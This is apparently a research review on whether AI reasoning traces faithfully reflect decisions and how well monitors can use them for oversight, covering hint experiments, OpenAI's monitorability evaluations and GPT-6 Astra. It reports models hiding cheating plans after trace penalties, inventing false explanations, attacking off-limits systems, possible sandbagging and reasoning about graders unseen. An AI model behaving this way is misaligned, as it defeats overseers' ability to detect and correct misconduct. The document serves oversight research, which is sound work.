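The choice of judge alone can change the result a lot. Young also used a procedure that accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. Under this procedure, 97% of traces acknowledged the professor hint. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the figure was 54%. The first procedure mostly measures whether the trace mentions the hint, while the second comes closer to measuring whether the trace gives the hint as a reason.

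Models acknowledged social pressure least often. When told they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged the claim only 36% of the time. They acknowledged rule-breaking much more often, with a rate of 79% for an answer key obtained through unauthorised access. This matters for safety because users who want a model to relax its rules often apply social pressure, for instance by claiming authority or saying that the model agreed to help before.

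Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but answers to multiple-choice questions are short and may omit most of the reasoning for that reason alone.

A trace that fails a hint test probably left out one factor that mattered, but the test doesn't show whether the rest of the trace was false or unimportant. The model may also have switched answers by chance in some cases, since each comparison uses only one run with the hint and one without.

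### Hints that act through a trace without appearing in it

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have read too much into these failures. They say a trace can leave out a hint because it is a compressed summary, and still contain reasoning that the model used.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of traces failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then tested those traces in two other ways. First, they replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis, which changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces in many settings and up to 60% in one setting. Second, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its direct answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the traces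 they could test contained a step that changed the direct answer when forgotten.

A third experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the trace the model writes without the hint and c_h the trace it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

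The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added and the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the new trace replaces the old one and the hint is left out of the question. If the hinted answer has a 10% probability at first, 30% with the hint and the old trace, and 45% with the new trace alone, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

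The professor hint had an indirect effect reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. A hint that stated the answer in the question's metadata had a mostly direct effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the metadata hint's indirect effect was negative, so the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

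This is good evidence that some traces affect the answer even when they don't mention what prompted it. But someone reading the trace sees only an argument for answer C, with no sign that a professor's opinion prompted it.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that models sometimes mention a hint if given more attempts. With the professor hint, a small Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 traces. They take this as a sign that many traces that omit the hint are merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, and someone who reads a single trace would usually find no mention of it. Extra attempts barely increased the small models' chance of mentioning the two less conspicuous hints.

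### Planting reasoning in the trace

Researchers can edit the trace itself instead of adding a hint to the prompt. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short and inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to three reasoning models, using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, which for the scientists was Einstein. The researchers planted a sentence in the trace with an instruction to leave him out, then let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself. One version gave a hateful reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The other gave a mild one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused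 his name.

When the item was missing, the researchers asked the model why. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed, hateful reason | Item still listed, mild reason | Disclosed, hateful reason | Disclosed, mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
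| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

All three models had included the item more than 99% of the time before the edit, so text in a trace can change an answer. The reasoning a model writes for itself may have less influence, because a planted order such as "I must avoid Einstein" is unusually blunt and leaving one name off a list is easy.

The low disclosure rates concern the reasons that the models gave afterwards, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The hateful sentence that mattered was in the raw trace, where an overseer with access would have found it at once. A user who could only ask the model would usually have received an invented reason, so asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for access to the trace.

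### Reading the answer before the trace ends

If a model settles on an answer early, the rest of its trace may only look like deliberation. Boppana and colleagues looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b by predicting the final answer from partial traces in three ways. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity, made the model answer immediately, and had a second model read the text so far and say whether it pointed to an answer.

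On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the text revealed the answer at nearly the same rate as the model's internal state did. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were closer together, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

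Changes of mind in the text often seemed genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout, and the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation about half as often per step as in the other responses. On one question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. When the model wrote about the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe's prediction switched. In general, though, the researchers could not reliably match individual changes in the text to changes in internal confidence.

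As with the refusal probes in the section on reasoning at deployment, an early prediction shows the model's likely answer but doesn't show that the rest of the trace is useless. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also changed the text. They tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal activity gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps.

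In 58% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy about 8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random point. These results are stronger evidence than the timing alone that much of the later text did not contribute to the answer.

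The 61.9% figure is harder to interpret. A careful trace that states its result only in the last line will not match the internal signal for many steps, even if every line helped produce the answer. The measure also varies oddly between models of different sizes. On one set of exam questions, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 90%, 19% and 90%, which suggests that something other than faithfulness, perhaps the format of the answers, has a large effect on the score.

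Li and colleagues also report that traces tended to improve accuracy most where the timing matched least. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that traces are more genuine on hard questions. But the correlation was moderate (−0.42), a single set of planning problems accounts for much of it, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant.

### Judged importance and actual importance

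Even when some steps matter, a reader may not be able to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model continue 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after. The importance of step a is

A = Q − V,

where V is the share of continuations from before the step that reach the model's original answer, and Q is the share from after it.

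In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The second remark led the model to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%. The first changed nothing, although the two remarks look equally important.

Du and colleagues then asked other models to identify, from the text alone, which steps mattered. Larger models did better than guessing but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for this task helped considerably on responses with wrong answers and much less on responses with right ones. Easier sets of problems produced fewer responses with any step that mattered.

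A necessary step can score zero. If every continuation would include the same calculation, writing it down now barely changes the odds, even though no answer would be right without it. The method finds the points where a response could have gone another way, which may be the most interesting ones for oversight.

### When the task needs the trace

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that the failures in the earlier hint experiments occurred because models could reach the answer without a trace, so the trace could be a rationalisation. When a task needs more steps than a single pass can carry out, the model has to write some of them down, where a reader can see them. When Emmons and colleagues tested such tasks, readers almost always detected what they were looking for.

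Bürger and colleagues accept part of this argument but show that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still leave out a factor that mattered. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 attributes and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted a trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one. Then they removed one attribute at a time and sampled at least a thousand traces in each experimental condition.

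Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the attribute in the record and p₀ the share without it. At least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses must owe something to the attribute. If removing the patient's sex lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, then R is 0.2, and a good trace should use the patient's sex as a reason in at least 20% of correct diagnoses. This avoids the problem of chance switches because it compares many runs, though it can't identify which individual answers the attribute affected.

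The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field recording a query about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never used either as a reason. When the researchers inserted either attribute only at the point where the model had settled on its diagnosis, it had 7% to 14% of its usual effect. Most of its influence must therefore have passed through the trace, as the influence of the professor's opinion did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment.

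Bürger and colleagues conclude that whether a trace reveals a factor depends on what the trace is necessary for. A model may need to write out a unit conversion, while a patient's age influences the result without appearing in the trace. They suspect that a factor will become visible when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on that factor in particular, which is probably what Emmons and colleagues tested. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues covered harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, and the idea of a "key" factor remains somewhat vague.

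### What this means for safety decisions

Almost all of these experiments used exam questions, diagnoses or lists, so applying their results to refusals requires some inference. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions most resembles Boppana and colleagues' recall questions. The model can usually refuse it without a trace, and Ri and colleagues could often predict refusals before any reasoning began. If the model does write a trace, it is more likely to be justifying a decision it has already made than still deciding.

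The justification in a reasoning trace may still be accurate. A model that refuses a request about bombs may write that bombs kill people, and that consideration may have caused the refusal. But the model would probably write the same sentence if it had reacted only to the word "bomb". A developer can distinguish these cases without trusting the trace by testing whether the model also refuses a request about bath bombs.

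When a model has to decode a request in writing, its trace shows what the request was. The model may then need only one more forward pass to decide how to respond, and the reasons it gives for that decision deserve no more trust than those for any other easy refusal.

Readers most want a faithful trace when a request is borderline. Suppose a user asks about painkiller doses and claims to be a nurse. That claim is the kind of social pressure that models acknowledged least in Young's tests. The trace might discuss only whether the information is publicly available, even though the claim changed the answer. Removing the claim and asking again many times, as Bürger and colleagues did with patient records, would reveal its effect.

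### Unfaithful traces as training data

The loss for training on traces has one term for writing the trace and one for giving the answer after it. Neither term depends on how the model that wrote the trace arrived at it, so a record of the reasoning behind a decision has the same effect on training as an identical text written afterwards to justify the decision. People similarly learn from mathematical proofs that look nothing like the way their authors found them.

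ThinkSafe has small models write their own refusals under an instruction to refuse, then deletes that instruction before training on the traces. The instruction presumably caused many of the refusals, since the models complied with a good share of harmful requests without it. The traces therefore leave out something that influenced the answers, yet training on them still made the models safer.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between how unfaithful a trace is and whether its answer is correct. A developer who keeps only the examples with good answers should therefore still expect unfaithful traces among them.

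The content of the trace does matter. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial maths problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. Some models learned from correct traces, some from traces with part of their text shuffled, and some from traces that belonged to other problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table shows the share of correct answers.

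| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so models trained on other problems' traces learned almost nothing that worked on long problems. Their 82% in the first column comes mostly from short problems they could solve without a useful trace. Light shuffling did no measurable harm, although none of the resulting traces passed the program's checks. Even the model trained on correct traces wrote invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems.

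Safety training starts from much larger models that can already reason, so the experiment's exact numbers won't apply. But it suggests that mismatched reasons could go unnoticed on easy tests and cause failures on unfamiliar requests. For training data, a developer should care more about whether the reasons support the answer than about whether they caused it.

The argument for unfaithful traces is weakest when the new model learns to write justifications instead of using its reasons. This can happen when the request alone is enough to predict the answer, because the second term of the loss can then be just as low if the model ignores the trace. Training on a thousand blunt requests that all end in refusal will teach the model to refuse and to write about harm, but not necessarily to connect the two. Something similar happened in the RAPO experiments, where rewarding only the safety analysis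 barely reduced harmful answers.

Better training examples would make the answer depend on something the model works out in the trace. A developer could pair two long requests that differ in only one detail, such as whether the user owns the computer system they want to break into, and train the model to identify that detail in its trace before deciding. After training, the developer could plant the wrong detail in the trace and see whether the decision changes. If it never does, the model has probably learned to write explanations that don't affect its decisions.

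Unfaithful traces can also hide a bias from reviewers of the training data. Suppose the first model helps users more readily when they claim to be doctors, but its traces never mention the claim. The new model can learn this preference from the answers, while a reviewer who reads the traces sees only plausible reasons for them. To catch the bias, the developer has to compare answers to the same request with and without the claim before training on them.

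Reinforcement learning can also reward a bad decision together with the excuse the model gives for it. Anthropic's models wrote false justifications after researchers rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. A developer who trained another model on those traces would be teaching it to give false reasons as well as wrong answers.

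## Keeping reasoning visible for oversight

A trace that leaves out some of a model's reasons can still help people catch misconduct, which gives developers a second reason to keep traces at deployment. Even if a model would behave the same way with thinking off, the text may help developers notice that something has gone wrong and work out why.

For oversight, a trace has to be monitorable, which is a weaker requirement than complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a reader who knows the times tables can still follow it.

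### Working out what an agent did

Traces have already helped people investigate real incidents. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, led an outside investigation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he said the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' traces.

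Anthropic also read traces after Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A log of its actions would have shown the upload but not this belief. The belief matters because a model that misjudges where it is needs different training from one that knowingly attacks real systems. It could have been an excuse, so investigators still have to compare it with what the model had seen.

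In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. OpenAI reports that in a subset of runs likely to lead to such attacks, the model considered the limits of the exercise in every trace. Failing to consider those limits therefore doesn't explain its failures.

### The position paper and OpenAI's tests

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about forty co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a position paper that called trace monitoring a new but fragile opportunity. They argued that a model has to write out some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks, and often does so on easier ones without needing to. Changes in training or design could weaken either the need or the tendency. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how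 to train and release models. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that, under the EU's code of practice, developers cover these points in a report they file with the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI published a set of measurements that December. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three types:

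- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask whether the monitor can detect a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

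The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

TPR is the percentage of cases with the behaviour that are flagged by the monitor, and TNR is the percentage of cases without the behaviour that are cleared. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because its TNR is zero.

Intervention tests need an extra step because a hint doesn't affect every answer. The researchers estimate how many answers it affected by comparing 30 runs with the hint to 30 runs without it, much as Bürger and colleagues did with patient records.

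In small samples, a hint that had no effect can look influential, and the monitor then loses points for missing an effect that didn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues found that this caused an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run. They now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether an effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that read only the actions and final output. Monitors given all three did better still. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped, and on o4-mini it helped more when the monitor could read the trace.

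Monitors did very poorly on at least one test, which measured whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear. This fits the hint experiments in the previous section, where models acknowledged social pressure least often.

OpenAI also compared models of different sizes. A small model that reasons for a long time can be about as capable as a large one that reasons briefly, and its traces reveal more. Choosing the small model requires extra computation and slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The company trained each size only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

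### What happens when training scores the trace

If traces reveal misconduct, a developer might be tempted to penalise a model whenever its trace contains a plan to cheat. Suppose a model earns 1 point on a programming task when the tests pass. It averages 0.4 points by working honestly and can always pass by cheating. The developer subtracts 0.8 points when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the trace.

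| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1.0 |

Penalizing cheating that appears in the reasoning trace makes honest work score higher than open cheating, but cheating that the trace doesn't reveal still scores highest. Whether training produces this hidden cheating depends partly on whether the model can cheat without writing out a plan.

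In a 2025 OpenAI experiment on programming tasks, a model penalized for traces that revealed an intention to cheat kept cheating at a significant rate but mostly stopped revealing the intention. As a result, the developer lost its best way of detecting the cheating. OpenAI hides traces from the judge in deliberative alignment to avoid this effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues describe a broader policy of avoiding strong direct pressure on traces in training.

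Anthropic has found it hard to keep reasoning traces away from graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's disclosures. A technical error let the reward function read the traces in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed traces in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

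In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that the larger incident could have changed how the model uses its reasoning, but describes the traces as generally legible and predictive of the model's actions. The 8% figure doesn't show how much pressure the traces were under, because a grader that can read a trace may still ignore it.

The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random grader inputs. If 8% of all grader inputs contain a trace, the chance of finding none in that sample is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A more thorough method is to alter only the trace in many training episodes and see whether the reward changes.

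Greenblatt suspects that these accidents affected Claude's traces less than ordinary training on answers did. Models don't sharply separate answers from traces, so a model that learns to write careful, presentable answers may start writing its traces the same way. If he is right, hiding traces from the grader reduces the pressure on them but doesn't remove it.

### Whether supervised safety traces do the same harm

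Supervised fine-tuning on safety traces, by contrast, does not reward the model for getting away with misconduct. It has no equivalent to the third row of the reward table, so it creates no direct incentive to hide a plan.

Training on example traces could still make a model's own traces less informative in two ways. First, the model may copy omissions. If the examples come from a model that never mentions social pressure, the new model learns not to mention it either. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about starting a new model's training on traces that an earlier model's training has already distorted. Second, the model may learn to write a standard safety paragraph regardless of what it is about to do. Zhang, Loye and colleagues made models safer by removing dangerous details and wavering from the training traces. But a monitor would want to see wavering, and a model that has never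 learned to write it down may still sometimes be close to complying with a harmful request.

The evidence doesn't show whether supervised safety traces do the same harm as penalties. The experiments with STAR-1 and ThinkSafe measured refusals and reasoning ability, not how much a monitor could learn from the trained model's traces. A developer can now test this, because OpenAI has released most of its monitorability datasets. The test would compare a model before training, after training on safe answers with traces, and after training on the same answers without traces. If monitorability falls only after training with traces, the traces are the likely cause.

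### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. One reason for confidence was that the models had little control over their traces. OpenAI measures this control by telling a model how to write its trace, such as discussing a genetics question without the word "chromosome". A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instructions 0.3% of the time in traces of 10,000 characters, and reinforcement learning had made models worse at following them.

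GPT-6 Astra, released in September, broke this pattern. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its control also increased during reinforcement learning.

Its traces revealed less even when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI compared the two models using three monitors, all of which could also read the request.

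| What the monitor reads | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the fall came from short traces that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also left the trace empty or nearly empty more often than its predecessor did. The difference was especially large at medium effort, where Astra wrote much less.

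In two environments, the gap remained even when the traces were long. One of them tested whether a patient's opinion influenced the answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to the opinion. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, which partly explains why the monitor that read only actions and outputs improved.

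Astra nevertheless did better on OpenAI's alignment tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a restriction after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, without a policy on asking for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a flag for serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

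The last row depends on how much the traces reveal, which is the property that got worse. OpenAI had a model judge the traces to identify misconduct in the coding simulation, so a model whose traces reveal less could be flagged less often without behaving better. The other rows concern visible behaviour and are less open to this problem.

Astra also wrote more often than its predecessor that it might be in a test, in 9.6% of the coding tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model raised the possibility, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This check helps only if the model writes down its suspicions. Apollo Research ran its own tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct in them were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, similarly objects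 to the phrase "better aligned" because OpenAI measured only a better score.

OpenAI decided that the alignment results justified the release. It also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant compute. Its monitor reads the trace and the actions together.

### Recurrent depth or rising ability

Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, meaning it reuses layers before emitting a token. A block of 20 layers that runs three times performs as many sequential steps as 60 separate layers. The results passed between rounds are lists of numbers, not text, so a monitor can't read them as it reads a trace.

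People who blame this design can cite Astra's performance without a reasoning trace. A model that can take more steps between tokens has to write fewer of them down. OpenAI found that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate number, with no room for working. Tests by the UK AISI suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

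OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, and fairly confident that no significant direct grading of traces took place. The timing gives some support to the claim about architecture, because a model's architecture normally stays fixed during reinforcement learning. The increase in control over that period must therefore have come from training, even if the design made it easier. Larger and better-trained models can also do more in each pass without any looping. Pachocki called the original press report "confused", though Infobae notes that he didn't deny the model had greater depth.

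But OpenAI's statement covers control over the trace, which is only part of the decline. The company also reports that control rose along with the ability to work without a trace, which extra depth should increase. This makes it hard for outsiders to separate the two explanations. A clean test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they reuse layers, then compare their monitorability at equal ability.

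OpenAI seems to accept in its later research that both matter. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that a study of the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra linked the loss of transparency to growing ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. It also reports that models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection in separate tests, so control is at most an indirect sign of risk.

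The trend has continued since September. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that trace monitoring was weaker again in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds that monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they read both the trace and the actions. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, another LessWrong commentary, says that within a year trace monitoring will very likely no longer do what developers now rely on it to do.

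Reading the reasoning trace can make a monitor miss more violations. In a UK AISI simulation reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 51% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read both the full trace and the actions, but 19% when it read only the actions. A developer should therefore test a monitor with and without the trace before relying on it. The developer could also run two monitors separately, with one reading only the actions so that a plausible explanation in the trace can't stop it from raising an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

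### What a developer loses by turning thinking off

When a model lets developers turn thinking off, how much oversight they lose by doing so depends on the product. In a simple chat service, most of the harm a model can do is in its answer, which the developer can read without the trace. The trace is more useful for overseeing an agent, because whether an agent's action is harmful can depend on why the agent took it.

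The main alternative to monitoring a model's reasoning is to monitor a log of its actions, including every tool call and result. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that a monitor can often recognise highly destructive actions from the log alone. It does less well when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. If a model does poorly on a piece of safety research, the monitor can't tell from the log whether the model lacked the ability or held back on purpose (sandbagging).

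Traces also help people tell false alarms from real misconduct. Suppose 600 of a million agent tasks involve serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of those and clears 99% of the other tasks. Its score is high, at 0.89, but it flags about 10,000 tasks without serious misconduct along with 540 that involve it. Someone has to review all of them, and has less evidence about each one if thinking was off.

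A second alternative is to read the model's internal activity. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used tools that pick out concepts inside the network or translate its activity into ordinary language. Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. During some unwanted actions, its internal activity represented rule-breaking or concealment, but its trace contained no clear sign of either. In a few training episodes, the model appeared to reason about its grader without writing any of this down.

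Such readings can therefore reveal things that a trace leaves out, and they work even when the model writes no trace. But they require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have, and the tools can produce wrong readings. Like traces, the readings could also lose their value if a developer trains the model to make them look innocent, because they may then improve while the behaviour stays the same.

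A third option is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about whether they had used a hint or done anything suspicious. This improved monitoring, especially when the first trace was short. Most of the new information came from the trace the model wrote while considering the follow-up, and its reply alone helped less. The developer can limit this extra reasoning to cases that look worth investigating. OpenAI suggests that follow-up questions might work even when the original answer had no trace, but its experiments were preliminary. Without an original trace, the model might also invent an explanation, as models did when researchers asked them why Einstein was missing from a list.

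A developer who turns thinking off can preserve some of these options by storing the complete text of each agent's run, including the system prompt and tool results, along with the exact version of the model. Running the stored text through that version again reproduces the model's internal activity almost exactly. Investigators could therefore apply better tools months later, although they couldn't recover a reasoning trace, because the model never wrote one.
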